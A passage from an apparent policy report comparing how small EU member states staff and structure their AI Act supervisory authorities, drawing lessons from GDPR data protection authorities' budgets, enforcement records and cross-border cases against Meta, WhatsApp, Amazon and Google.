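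Lithuania and Slovenia otherwise differ a lot in structure. Lithuania has one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. Slovenia, which has fewer inhabitants, has several market surveillance authorities and five notifying authorities, including the ministries responsible for the economy, the information society and infrastructure. Finland and Ireland have four notifying authorities each. Splitting the notifying role by sector keeps it with people who know the products, but each body must understand the AI Act's approval procedure even if it receives one application in five years, or none. A state of 2.1 million people seems to gain little from having five bodies learn the same procedure.

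Ireland has gone furthest in spreading the supervision itself among existing regulators. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment says the purpose was to use the country's existing regulatory experience. Finland has done much the same with bodies such as its energy authority and medicines agency. Inspectors who know medical devices keep checking them, and manufacturers keep dealing with the same authority. The government also avoids the cost of building a large new agency, at least at first.

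A small country that appoints many authorities may spread its specialists too thinly. Suppose Latvia followed the ministry's report, appointed 13 authorities and gave each half a post (an invented figure) for AI. It would pay for six and a half posts, not far short of the eight-person authority in the earlier example, but nobody would work on AI full time. The person in each half-post would also have to spend some of that time on training, reporting and meetings. Some authorities might handle only one AI case a year and have to relearn the procedure each time.

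Someone also has to decide which authority handles borderline cases. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring tool, but not the tool the same bank uses to sort job applicants, because hiring is not a financial service. The rejected shop worker in Riga cannot be expected to know this. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre would be the contact point and could forward her complaint if it had staff who knew which authority was responsible.

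Ireland has tried to deal with both problems by setting up a central body, the AI Office of Ireland. The office is the contact point, coordinates the other authorities and supports their joint investigations. It is also supposed to give them access to shared technical experts, so a railway inspector who deals with an AI system once a year could borrow a machine-learning engineer for a month. This seems the best version of the decentralised model for a small state, but it depends on whether the office has engineers to lend. For the very smallest states, one or two authorities look like the safer choice.

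### Luxembourg's bill and Estonia's delay

Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, eight months before the deadline, but it had not become law by June 2026. The bill would make the National Commission for Data Protection the main market surveillance authority and contact point. The commission is independent and has long experience with multinational companies, which few other authorities in a country of 680,000 people could match. But it would have to handle AI cases alongside its GDPR work, and if urgent cases under both laws arrived together, it would have to decide which to delay.

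The bill adds three notifying authorities: the accreditation office, the medicines agency and the government's data protection commissioner (a different body from the National Commission). Luxembourg therefore plans to concentrate supervision and divide the approval of certifiers. The opposite would be easier to defend for a small state, because the supervisor has to examine the product and so needs more sector knowledge than a body that approves certifiers.

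Estonia's place at the bottom of the list is surprising, given its reputation for digital public services. Its Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications attended an AI Board meeting in September 2024, but by June 2026 Estonia had appointed neither of the required authorities. Cabas Arráiz places Estonia among the centralised countries in September, which suggests that the government at least had a model in mind. Croatia had also appointed neither authority by June, though a state office for digital development represented it at the Board.

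In the short run, Estonia's delay has little effect on companies because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. It affects the public more because the bans already apply. Someone in Tallinn whose employer used emotion recognition at work would have no market surveillance authority to complain to. The delay will cause more problems during 2027, when Estonia has to have a sandbox running by August and be ready for stand-alone high-risk systems by December. An authority founded that spring would have to recruit staff, write its procedures and open the sandbox at the same time.

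### Forty-four people in Malta

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority had 44 employees at the end of 2025, up 37.5 percent from a year earlier, which implies it had 32 then. This is a large agency for a country of Malta's size. Germany would need one with about 6,400 people to have as many per inhabitant.

Few of the 44 supervise AI, however. According to the report, 36 percent of them, or 16 people, are in technical or specialised roles, and 43 percent, or 19 people, are senior or middle managers. Some of the managers surely have technical backgrounds, but the number of staff who could examine the workings of a hiring tool is much smaller than 44.

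Those 16 specialists also have a lot of other work. The authority began as a certifier of what Maltese law calls innovative technology arrangements, and the government has kept adding to its duties. Its organisation chart has units for AI, data governance, cybersecurity, supervision and certification, as well as for a digital wallet, an innovation hub, training, business development and marketing. In 2025 it launched Malta's first national supercomputing facility and absorbed the eSkills Malta Foundation, which promotes digital skills. It planned to start on quantum technology in 2026.

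If a third of the specialists worked full-time on the AI Act, which is only a guess, Malta would have about five. In the earlier example, fixed duties alone took the work of four and a half people. Lawyers and administrators could take over some of those duties, and the data protection commissioner also has staff. Even so, Malta would have enough staff for very few investigations like the one in Riga.

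The growth from 32 to 44 shows that a small state can expand an authority quickly, though part of it may be the foundation's staff changing employer, and nine people moved into their posts from inside the authority. The authority is also trying to train its own people. It hosted 19 interns from the University of Malta and Malta's main vocational college, took on 17 students for the summer, and gave its employees an average of 44.5 hours of training. This may well produce good officials in five years, but an intern can't defend a test before a judge in 2028, and the companies under supervision will want to hire graduates who have learned how AI supervision works.

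For comparison, the AI safety unit in the Commission's AI Office has about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*.

### Counting AI posts elsewhere

The same caution applies to nearly all the authorities, because they also supervise other things. Most people at the telecoms regulators of Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia deal with networks, frequencies and post. The Bundesnetzagentur also regulates electricity, gas and railways, so counting all its staff would greatly overstate Germany's capacity to supervise AI. A total for Ireland's 15 authorities would include bank examiners and railway inspectors. The relevant figures are how many people work mainly on the AI Act and how many of them can test a system.

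Such a count would miss one advantage of large regulators. If the Bundesnetzagentur needs a statistician for two months, it can probably find one in another department. An authority with 44 employees, only 16 of them specialists of any kind, has far fewer people to draw on.

The Irish government's announcements of the AI Office of Ireland name its chief executive and the seven members of its board, but don't give a budget or the number of posts, so it is unclear how many engineers the office can lend. The chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and earlier worked at the utilities regulator. That is useful experience for someone who has to get 15 authorities to work together.

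Irish regulators cannot count on getting the posts they ask for. In June 2026, The Irish Times' *Department of Public Expenditure objected to CRU adding up to 190 staff* (2026) reported that Ireland's spending ministry opposed a plan that would have nearly doubled the utilities regulator's staff. The ministry did not want "an increase in the intensity of regulation and oversight" in electricity, gas and water. The dispute was not about AI, and 190 posts is a large request, but the ministry objected to closer supervision itself and could raise the same objection to a growing AI office.

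The reports on staff and funding that Article 70(6) of the AI Act requires every two years have not yet produced comparable figures. The first were due on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for appointing the authorities, so many states had little or nothing to report. The second round, due in August 2027, should be more informative, but the article does not require anyone to publish the reports. A government that reports having only two AI specialists may therefore face questions from other governments on the AI Board but not from its own parliament.

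Publishing the reports would help most if they separated AI posts from total staff and engineers from administrators, and also showed how long vacancies stay open. An authority with three of its six funded posts empty has a recruitment problem that more money may not solve, especially if public pay scales stop it from matching what a bank or software company pays.

### Supervisors that also promote AI

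The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The GDPR is stricter, requiring data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" and specifying what that means. Outside sensitive fields such as policing, the AI Act does not rule out a ministry as supervisor. Hungary has made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority.

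In the smaller states, ministers and ministries mostly act as notifying authorities. Ireland has two ministers in that role, for enterprise and for transport, Finland has two ministries, and Slovenia has at least three. A minister in that role who wants to protect a local AI company cannot simply drop a case against it, but could be lenient with a certifier that brings business to the country, and that certifier's certificates are valid across the EU. Slovakia's draft law goes further and would make the Ministry of Justice a market surveillance authority for part of the field.

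Lithuania gave the notifying role to its Innovation Agency, which exists to help businesses innovate. This could also create a conflict of interest, because companies that want to sell AI products benefit from having a quick and friendly certifier nearby.

Malta is the most obvious case of one authority both promoting and supervising technology. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's mission is to direct and facilitate "the secure and optimal uptake of digital innovation". In 2025 its innovation hub supported 57 start-ups, up from seven before, and companies can use the supercomputer. If one of those start-ups sells a high-risk system in 2028, the authority will have to supervise a company it helped to build. The chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, writes that the authority's role is moving from setting up rules to "actively enabling a Digital State by Design", which does not suggest that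 supervision will get the larger share of new money.

A small country has decent reasons to combine advising AI companies with supervising them. Advising a start-up on risk management takes the same skills as spotting poor risk management, and Malta has few engineers with those skills. Strictly separating the roles would leave a state of its size with two weak bodies. Officials who have watched companies build AI systems will also write better requests for documents. The AI Act itself partly mixes the roles by requiring states to run sandboxes and advise small companies.

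Cases that never start are a greater danger than open favouritism. The Act sets no deadline for ordinary complaints or evaluations, so an authority that favours a company can put off its case without breaking any rule. Outsiders could not tell this from a shortage of staff. Having separate managers for support and enforcement would reduce the risk, as would publishing how many complaints the authority received and what happened to them.

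### The Irish argument over independence

Ireland has debated the independence of its AI office more openly than most countries. In October 2025 the government planned to place the office inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, which is responsible for attracting investment and creating jobs. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, opposed the plan before a parliamentary committee. RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government* reported that the group wanted an independent body with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts, like the Data Protection Commission.

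The parliamentary committee on AI also asked for an independent office with proper resources. According to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*, the committee was concerned about a conflict of interest between the state's own use and design of AI and its support for the regulators. A welfare department that scores claimants with an AI system is a deployer like any other, so an office run by the government would have to help supervise other parts of the government.

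The Irish government gave way on the legal form. Its outline of the law, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, proposed an independent statutory body "under the remit of" the department. The full bill followed on 19 June 2026 with 139 sections, according to the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). It became law about a month later. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, told parliament during the debate that the enforcement structures had to be in place by 2 August, as The Anglo-Celt reported in *Government introduces AI Bill*.

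The Council for Civil Liberties got part of what it had asked for. The office is a separate legal body whose job is to provide technical expertise, but it has a chief executive and a board instead of a commissioner. One of its tasks is to "drive AI innovation and adoption", so it still combines promotion with supervision, as the department did. Smyth's title combines the two as well, since she is also responsible for trade promotion.

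Ireland's AI office, Oifig IS na hÉireann, still has links to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The minister approved all seven board members, according to the department's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*. One of them, Michelle Kearney, works in the department and led the preparations for the office. Another, Donal Rooney, is a non-executive director of Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that helps Irish companies grow. Two more hold senior AI posts at the media company Shutterstock and the fund services group Carne, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The others are a former senior civil servant, who chairs the board, a professor of law and a professor of computing.

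Most of these choices are defensible. Kearney knows the office better than anyone, and a board without people from industry would understand less about how companies use AI. The board governs the office but does not decide cases, which stay with the 15 authorities, so an Irish company under investigation by the Central bank or the Data Protection Commission would gain little from a friend on the board. The 2026 Act also provides for independent adjudication and court oversight of sanctions.

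The office's influence is more indirect. It will shape the common approach that the 15 authorities follow, run a sandbox for start-ups, and help decide who gets the shared experts. If two authorities want the same engineer in the same month, one to investigate a large employer and the other to advise a promising company, an office with a duty to promote AI has a reason to favour the second request. A separate budget for investigations would make it harder to put advice to companies first.

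## Staff and budgets of data protection authorities under the GDPR

The AI Act requires every state to give its authorities adequate staff, money and equipment, but it doesn't say how much. Since 2018, Article 52(4) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has similarly required each state to give its data protection authority the people, money and technical means it needs to work effectively. How governments have treated that duty is the best available guide to how they will treat the newer one. In Malta, the data protection commissioner now has work under both laws.

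### Staff and money per inhabitant

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities meet, collects figures on their resources. For each state, the table gives the authority's staff and budget for the same year. The figures for Malta and Cyprus come from their questionnaire replies, which the EDPB (2023) published, and those for Lithuania come from the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022). The trade publication Compliance Week and the law firm Alston & Bird reported the Irish and German budgets from an earlier EDPB survey.

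| State | Year | Staff | Staff per million inhabitants | Budget | Budget per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 2023 | 15 | 26 | €0.70 million | €1.20 |
| Cyprus | 2023 | 20 | 20 | €0.86 million | €0.90 |
| Lithuania | 2022 | 56 | 19 | €1.64 million | €0.60 |
| Ireland | 2021 | 190 | 35 | €19.1 million | €3.50 |
| Germany | 2021 | 1,000 | 12 | €94.8 million | €1.10 |

Small states appear to staff their data protection authorities generously relative to population. Malta has twice as many staff per inhabitant as Germany, which is well ahead of the other large states. Based on staff numbers from the EDPB (2023), Spain had about 5 staff per million inhabitants in 2023, France 4 and Italy between 2 and 3.

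Budgets are harder to compare, because authorities differ in what they have to pay for. The Cypriot authority told the EDPB that its budget rose from €391,000 in 2021 to €863,000 in 2023, while its staff fell from 22 to 20. The 2021 budget can hardly have covered 22 salaries, so some of the pay probably came from elsewhere in the state budget.

Staff per inhabitant is also misleading because data protection authorities, like AI authorities, have duties that do not shrink with population. One is taking part in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose secretariat organised more than 500 meetings in 2025, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025*. In 2023 Cyprus devoted the time of three of its 20 staff, or 15 percent, to the Board's activities. Germany devoted 26 posts, little more than 2 percent of its total, and Malta devoted one.

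Suppose each authority needs ten people for its fixed duties (a number chosen only for illustration). Malta would then have five left for cases, or about 9 per million inhabitants. Germany has 18 separate data protection authorities, so it would need 180 people for fixed duties and have 820 left, or about 10 per million. Malta would lose its twofold lead. If the fixed duties took only five people per authority, Malta would stay ahead, so the comparison depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

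A country with a small population can still have a large caseload. Malta's data protection authority received 649 complaints in 2022, or about 1,140 per million inhabitants, compared with about 390 per million in Germany (32,300 complaints) and about 70 per million in Croatia (271 complaints). Complaints in Malta had more than quadrupled since 2019, while the authority's staff stayed at 14 or 15 from 2020 to 2023.

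### What the authorities say they lack

Alston & Bird reported that in the Board's 2021 survey, only 18 percent of authorities said their budget was sufficient and only 14 percent said they had enough staff. The authorities were assessing themselves, and an agency that says it has enough money is unlikely to get more, so the details they gave are more convincing than the percentages.

Estonia's authority told the EDPB in 2022 that it had filled only 16 posts, for lack of money, and that staff turnover had been above 30 percent for two years. Latvia and Lithuania said they could not match private-sector pay. Auditors at Lithuania's justice ministry found that the country's main data protection authority needed 32 more posts, but it got 14. Slovakia's authority had lost staff in 2021, had not recovered, and called its situation "very critical". Large states had gaps too. Italy's authority had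 filled 139 of the 200 posts provided for by law.

Staff then grew by more than a quarter in 14 member states between 2020 and 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Yet only five authorities told the Board in 2023 that they had enough people, and 57 percent said they were not properly equipped to cooperate on cross-border cases. The work had probably grown as fast as the staff, and authorities would probably report a shortage at any staffing level.

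*GDPR in practice* (2024), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 70 interviews with representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states, held between June 2022 and June 2023. The interviews have the same weakness as a questionnaire, since everyone interviewed worked for an authority, but they show better how a shortage of resources affects the work. Authorities often put complaints first because they have to handle each one and a court can check whether they did, though many authorities consider most complaints trivial or unfounded. Investigations that authorities start themselves come later, if at all, although these can uncover breaches that no complainant would notice.

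Authorities also told the agency that they lacked people who understood new technologies. The shortage dates back to at least 2020, when a report by the browser maker Brave found that only six national authorities had more than ten specialist technical investigators and that seven EU states had one or two, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. Most of the staff were lawyers. Lawyers alone can handle many data protection complaints, but they could not run the paired-CV test on a hiring tool.

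### Ireland's growth and Austria's cuts

Ireland shows that a small state can greatly expand its data protection authority when it has a strong reason to spend. Its Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Dublin. The authority grew from 145 staff in 2020 to 213 in early 2024. It had 251 a year later, according to Kroet's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role*, and 295 by the end of 2025, according to its own *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The European Commission credited Ireland with 79 percent growth between 2020 and 2024, the most in the EU, but this relied on a forecast of 260 staff that the authority had not reached by the start of 2025.

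In July 2025 the Irish authority asked for €39.8 million for the following year, about €10 million more than it had. It expected new EU laws on AI, political advertising and complaint procedures to add greatly to its work. It noted that the European Commission had 270 people working on the Digital Services Act alone, with €55 million to support them, while its own 280 staff covered everything on €29.4 million. The government gave it about €3 million extra. These figures come from documents obtained for The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) and from the later budget announcement.

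The authority faced limits on hiring as well as on money. It had planned to hire 78 people in 2025, but the spending ministry, which later opposed the utilities regulator's expansion, told it to pause recruitment for four to six weeks. Its staff grew by 44 that year.

The authority's work grew much faster than its funding, which rose 10 percent in a tight budget. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, up 45 percent. It concluded 11,734, up 12 percent, with about 18 percent more staff at the end of the year than at the start. It received about 600 more cases than it concluded in 2024, and more than 4,400 more in 2025. Its chair, Des Hogan, said that many complainants had used AI, which made their submissions longer and more complex, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026).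 AI supervisors should expect similar growth in the number and complexity of complaints.

Austria has about nine million people and is not one of the smaller states. Its data protection authority's budget more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, the second-largest increase in the EU, but the government then cut it. In 2024 the authority had 53 employees and 19 administrative interns, who had to leave after 12 months, usually just as they had become useful. After another budget cut for 2026, the authority expected that it would not be able to replace most of the interns.

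The authority responded by saying it would comment on draft laws only in exceptional cases, and would start an investigation itself only if someone outside supplied concrete grounds to suspect a serious breach. Until late 2023 it had been one of the most active in the EU in starting its own investigations, with 1,681 in five and a half years. In October 2025 epicenter.works and noyb, a Viennese privacy group that brings many GDPR cases, complained to the European Commission that Austria was breaching Article 52(4). EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* (2025) sides with the complainants, since epicenter.works belongs to the EDRi network, but the restrictions it describes come from the authority's own newsletter.

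Austria's case shows that an authority can face cuts even after several good years, and even in a wealthy country with a larger population. It also shows that the duty to fund authorities is weakly enforced. The European Commission's 2024 report listed several infringement procedures against states, but none over funding. They concerned the independence of authorities and people's right to go to court when an authority fails to handle a complaint. Article 52(4) doesn't specify a staff size or budget, so the Commission would have to prove that a particular authority has too few resources for its work, and a government can always reply that the authority should work more efficiently.

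### Whether more staff meant more enforcement

Data protection authorities with more staff do not consistently take more corrective decisions, a category that covers fines, reprimands, warnings and orders. Germany's authorities, which have the most staff, took the most in 2022, with 3,261. But Estonia took 332 in the year when it reported 16 filled posts, while Poland took 36 with 259 staff and the Netherlands 17 with about 174.

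An Estonian official does not necessarily do 200 times as much work as a Dutch one. Estonia's decisions are probably mostly short orders in routine cases, while one decision against a large company can take years. National procedures also differ, and some authorities settle with a company where others would issue a reprimand. But staff numbers clearly don't explain the differences in decisions, or in investigations that authorities started themselves. According to the EDPB, Latvia opened 405 such investigations between May 2018 and late 2023, Ireland 88, the Netherlands 65 and Malta three.

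Tracking the same authorities over time is a fairer test than comparing different ones, because each authority's counting methods should vary less. Authorities in Germany, Spain, Italy and Bulgaria all added staff and took more corrective decisions between 2020 and 2022.

| State | Growth in staff, 2020 to 2022 | Growth in corrective decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 7% | 44% |
| Italy | 10% | 64% |
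| Germany | 15% | 26% |
| Bulgaria | 15% | 24% |

Decisions grew faster than staff in all four states, and fastest in the two that hired least. Extra staff may well have helped, but something else must have contributed, perhaps experience with a law that was only two years old in 2020. Data from four authorities over two years is too limited to establish why decisions increased.

The next table shows budget growth, decisions and fines for the data protection authorities of the twelve smaller states. The budget figures and decisions come from the EDPB's 2023 review, and the fines come from its report for 2025.

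| State | Budget growth, 2020 to 2024 | Corrective decisions, 2022 | Fines, 2025 | Total fines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 36% | Not supplied | 2 | €22,500 |
| Luxembourg | 34% | 22 | 7 | €216,000 |
| Cyprus | 130% | 41 | 13 | €92,500 |
| Estonia | 93% | 332 | 5 | €3.1 million |
| Latvia | 52% | 234 | 5 | €326,000 |
| Slovenia | 17% | 271 | 80 | €170,000 |
| Lithuania | 58% | 308 | 5 | €27,000 |
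| Croatia | 33% | 89 | 13 | €6.7 million |
| Ireland | 64% | Not supplied | 4 | €530.8 million |
| Slovakia | 6% | Not supplied | 542 | €469,000 |
| Finland | 31% | 81 | 3 | €3.8 million |
| Denmark | 26% | Not supplied | 2 | €13,300 |

The median budget increase from 2020 to 2024 was 35 percent in the smaller states and 58 percent in the thirteen larger states with available figures. Prices in the EU rose by more than a fifth over that period, so the authorities in Slovenia and Slovakia could buy less in 2024 than in 2020.

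Slovakia nevertheless imposed 542 fines in 2025, more than any other state, including Germany. They averaged about €865, and Ireland's four fines brought in more than a thousand times as much in total. Neither the number of fines nor their total is a good measure of how well people's data is protected, and a government that wanted to look strict could easily increase the number of fines.

Critics of GDPR enforcement often judge it by fines. According to noyb, only about 1.3 percent of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine. Austria was close to that in 2024, with 62 fines and 3,813 complaints. The usual reply is that most complaints don't call for a fine, because the complaint is unfounded or an order to hand over or delete the data solves the problem. Malta's record supports this. Its commissioner made 245 binding decisions in 2023 and found an infringement in 121, according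 to the IDPC's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2023* (2025), but had reported only three fines by autumn 2023. Fines alone therefore understate the office's work. National law also affects the number of fines. In Denmark only courts can impose GDPR fines, and Slovenia lacked the legislation to impose them until 2023.

The reply is right about individual complaints but less convincing for companies that profit from breaking the law. A reprimand costs such a company nothing, and an order only makes it stop. A count of how many companies changed their behaviour after a decision would settle the argument, but the Board's figures don't include one.

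### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Recruitment is the problem most likely to recur under the AI Act. AI authorities hire on the same public pay scales that Latvia and Lithuania blamed for their shortages, and they need engineers more than data protection authorities do. If Estonia could not keep staff at an established authority, a new one will struggle to keep machine-learning specialists. The GDPR record also suggests that governments fund an authority in proportion to what is at stake for them. Ireland's ability to host the largest technology companies depends partly on its reputation as a supervisor, and the Irish authority made this argument when it requested funding. Latvia has no comparable reason to pay for supervising hiring tools.

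AI authorities should have an easier start in one way, because complaints are less likely to take up all their time. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that holds personal data, whereas relatively few companies make high-risk AI systems, and the AI Act gives complainants no right to a decision.

Underfunding of AI authorities will be harder to see, however, because many are part of larger regulators. The GDPR requires each data protection authority to have a separate public budget, so outsiders can notice a cut and complain about it, as they did in Austria. The AI Act has no such rule, so a telecoms regulator in Vilnius could move its two AI specialists to other work without any change in the state budget.

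Malta's supervision of police data is the closest preview from the GDPR years of supervision under the AI Act, although it falls under the GDPR's sister law, the Law Enforcement Directive (LED). In its reply for the EDPB's *Report on the application of the LED under Article 62 LED* (2026), the Maltese commissioner's office reported four investigations of police and similar authorities between January 2022 and August 2025, all prompted by complaints. The police and the home affairs ministry also regularly asked for its advice, which can prevent problems.

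In 2025 Maltese law enforcement authorities began to discuss using remote biometric identification, which can recognise people's faces from a distance, in the airport terminal. The plan was at a very early stage, and the data protection commissioner gave written advice on what the AI Act allows. If the system goes ahead, the commissioner's office will have to inspect it without waiting for a complaint, because few travellers will know that a camera has matched their face against a police list.

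## How GDPR cases against large companies came to Ireland and Luxembourg

When a company uses personal data across the EU, the GDPR gives one national authority the lead in cases against it. Ireland's authority leads for Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and Luxembourg's leads for Amazon. This "one-stop shop" spares a company up to 27 parallel investigations and gives it a single decision to comply with or appeal. It also makes people in Germany or Poland depend on a small state to enforce their rights.

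### How the one-stop shop works

The lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can put those decisions into effect, that office is the main establishment instead. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it.

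An office in Dublin makes Ireland a company's lead authority only if that office decides how the company uses personal data. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million without referring the case to Ireland, because it found that Google's Irish company did not yet make those decisions for the data concerned. Google gave the Irish company that responsibility the same month, and Ireland became its lead authority.

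Someone in Vienna can still complain to the Austrian authority, which passes the complaint to the lead authority and stays involved. The lead authority investigates and must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned "without delay", but the GDPR sets no deadline. The others have four weeks to object, and they must give reasons and explain what risk the draft poses to people's rights. If the lead authority accepts the objections, it sends them a revised draft, and they have two weeks to respond.

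If the lead authority rejects the other authorities' objections, the dispute goes to the EDPB. Its members decide by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two if the matter is complex (EDPB, *Binding decision 1/2021*, 2021). If they miss that deadline, they have two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the EDPB's, and defend it if the company challenges it in the national courts.

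As an exception, any authority can act alone in an emergency, on its own territory and for up to three months, and ask the EDPB for an urgent ruling. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, did this in 2023 over Meta's targeted advertising, and the EDPB told Ireland to impose final measures. The exception covers urgent risks, so an authority cannot use it to take over a case just because it has waited a long time for a draft.

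The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *5 years* (2023) lists the lead authorities of 31 large technology companies. Ireland led for 14 of them and Luxembourg for two, compared with five for Germany and three for France. The Council chose the companies itself, so these shares are only a rough guide. Eight companies accounted for 87 percent of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland, which shows how much a few head offices shaped the Irish authority's work.

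### The WhatsApp case

The Irish authority opened an inquiry into WhatsApp on 10 December 2018, after complaints from several people and a request from Germany's federal authority. The inquiry examined whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. It also covered people who had never used the app but whose phone numbers WhatsApp had taken from its users' address books.

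An investigator wrote a report, and a separate decision-maker then began work on the decision. WhatsApp commented on the investigator's draft report, the preliminary findings and the proposed penalties. On 24 December 2020, two years after opening the inquiry, Ireland sent its draft decision to the other authorities. In the draft, Ireland found that WhatsApp had given users 59 percent of the required information and had given non-users none of it, and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

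Eight authorities objected, two of them German. The German federal authority called the fine "hardly noticeable for the undertaking", meaning the whole Facebook group, and noted that the breaches affected 326 million users and 125 million non-users. Hungary argued that WhatsApp had acted deliberately. Poland suspected that Ireland had based its range for the fine on the French fine on Google.

Ireland replied that it had looked at the French fine only after working out its own, to check for consistency. It argued that a company's turnover set the maximum fine but should not largely determine the amount. It also declined to give more weight to an earlier Dutch investigation of WhatsApp, because doing so could make the decision harder to defend in the Irish courts. None of its proposed compromises satisfied everyone, and it referred the dispute to the EDPB on 3 June 2021.

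The EDPB told Ireland to raise its proposed fine on WhatsApp and to take all the breaches into account, not only the most serious. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* set the fine at €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times the first proposal. This came to about 50 cents for each person affected, instead of 7 to 11 cents.

| Stage | End date | Days | Share of the total |
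|---|---|---|---|
| Irish inquiry and draft decision | 24 December 2020 | 745 | 76% |
| Objections, replies and attempts at compromise | 3 June 2021 | 161 | 16% |
| EDPB procedure | 28 July 2021 | 55 | 6% |
| Irish final decision | 20 August 2021 | 23 | 2% |

Three quarters of the time had therefore passed before any other authority could object to a draft. The dispute itself took about eight months.

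WhatsApp challenged the fine in the Irish courts and the EDPB's decision in the EU's General Court. The General Court refused to hear the case in December 2022, saying that a company could challenge only the final national decision. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026 and sent the case back (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). More than seven years after the inquiry began, the General Court now has to consider whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR.

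The ruling also matters for other cases. The EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, lists seven more pending actions that Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok have brought against EDPB decisions. The Irish High Court had also postponed Meta's appeal against a €265 million fine until an EU court decided a related WhatsApp case, according to Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines*. In a separate action, Meta argues that the Irish constitution allows only courts to impose such large penalties.

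### Luxembourg's case against Amazon

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, began investigating Amazon in 2019 after a complaint in France. In summer 2021 it found that Amazon had no valid legal basis for using people's data to target advertising, and had not informed them properly. It fined the company €746 million, then the largest GDPR fine, and ordered it to change its practices or pay a further €746,000 a day. ICCL's count of overruled decisions includes none from Luxembourg.

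Amazon appealed that October. According to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746m GDPR fine*, the first hearing took place in January 2024, and the administrative tribunal rejected the appeal in March 2025. Amazon appealed again, and on 12 March 2026 the higher Administrative Court annulled the fine.

The court upheld the main findings against Amazon, according to CNPD (2026), but held that the CNPD had to reconsider the fine because of a later ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Since that ruling, an authority has to establish that a company acted at least negligently before fining it. The CNPD therefore has to consider whether Amazon was negligent and then decide on a penalty again.

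Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) called the outcome a win for Amazon, and financially it was. But the court also noted that Amazon had complied, before the hearing, with the order to change its practices. That probably matters more to Amazon's customers than whether Luxembourg collects the €746 million.

The case also partly supports Ireland's caution. The Irish draft decision on WhatsApp had examined negligence in detail, although the other authorities thought the fine it proposed was far too low. Luxembourg imposed a much larger fine after about two years, but must redo part of the work.

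### Ireland's fines and how long they took

In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States, replacing Amazon's fine as the largest under the GDPR. It also fined Instagram €405 million in 2022, TikTok €345 million in 2023 and LinkedIn €310 million in 2024. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million over location data. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) traces that decision to complaints made as early as 2018.

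The table compares some of these cases. Most of the amounts and decision dates come from the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. The opening dates for the Meta and TikTok cases come from the year and month in the Commission's file numbers.

| Case | Opened | Decided | Time taken | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: data copied from Facebook profiles | April 2021 | November 2022 | 1 year 7 months | €265 million |
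| WhatsApp: information for users and non-users | December 2018 | August 2021 | 2 years 8 months | €225 million |
| Meta: transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok: transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months | €530 million |
| Meta: 2018 Facebook security breach | October 2018 | December 2024 | 6 years 2 months | €251 million |
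| Google: location data | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months | €403 million |
| Tinder: requests for personal data | January 2020 | November 2026 | 6 years 10 months | €11 million |

The companies have paid very little of this money. By 20 April 2026, Ireland had imposed fines of €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, of which €17 million came from a single fine on Meta. In September, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that the total had reached about €4.5 billion, with still barely €20 million paid. Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and the authority cannot collect it while an appeal is pending.

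A company with good lawyers can therefore delay paying a fine for years after losing the case, but it may have to change its practices in the meantime. Google, for example, has six months to comply with the order that came with its fine.

### The critics' case and Ireland's reply

ICCL called Ireland "the bottleneck of enforcement". It reported that the EDPB had overruled 75 percent of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations. The EDPB had overruled only one other country's authority, France's, and only once.

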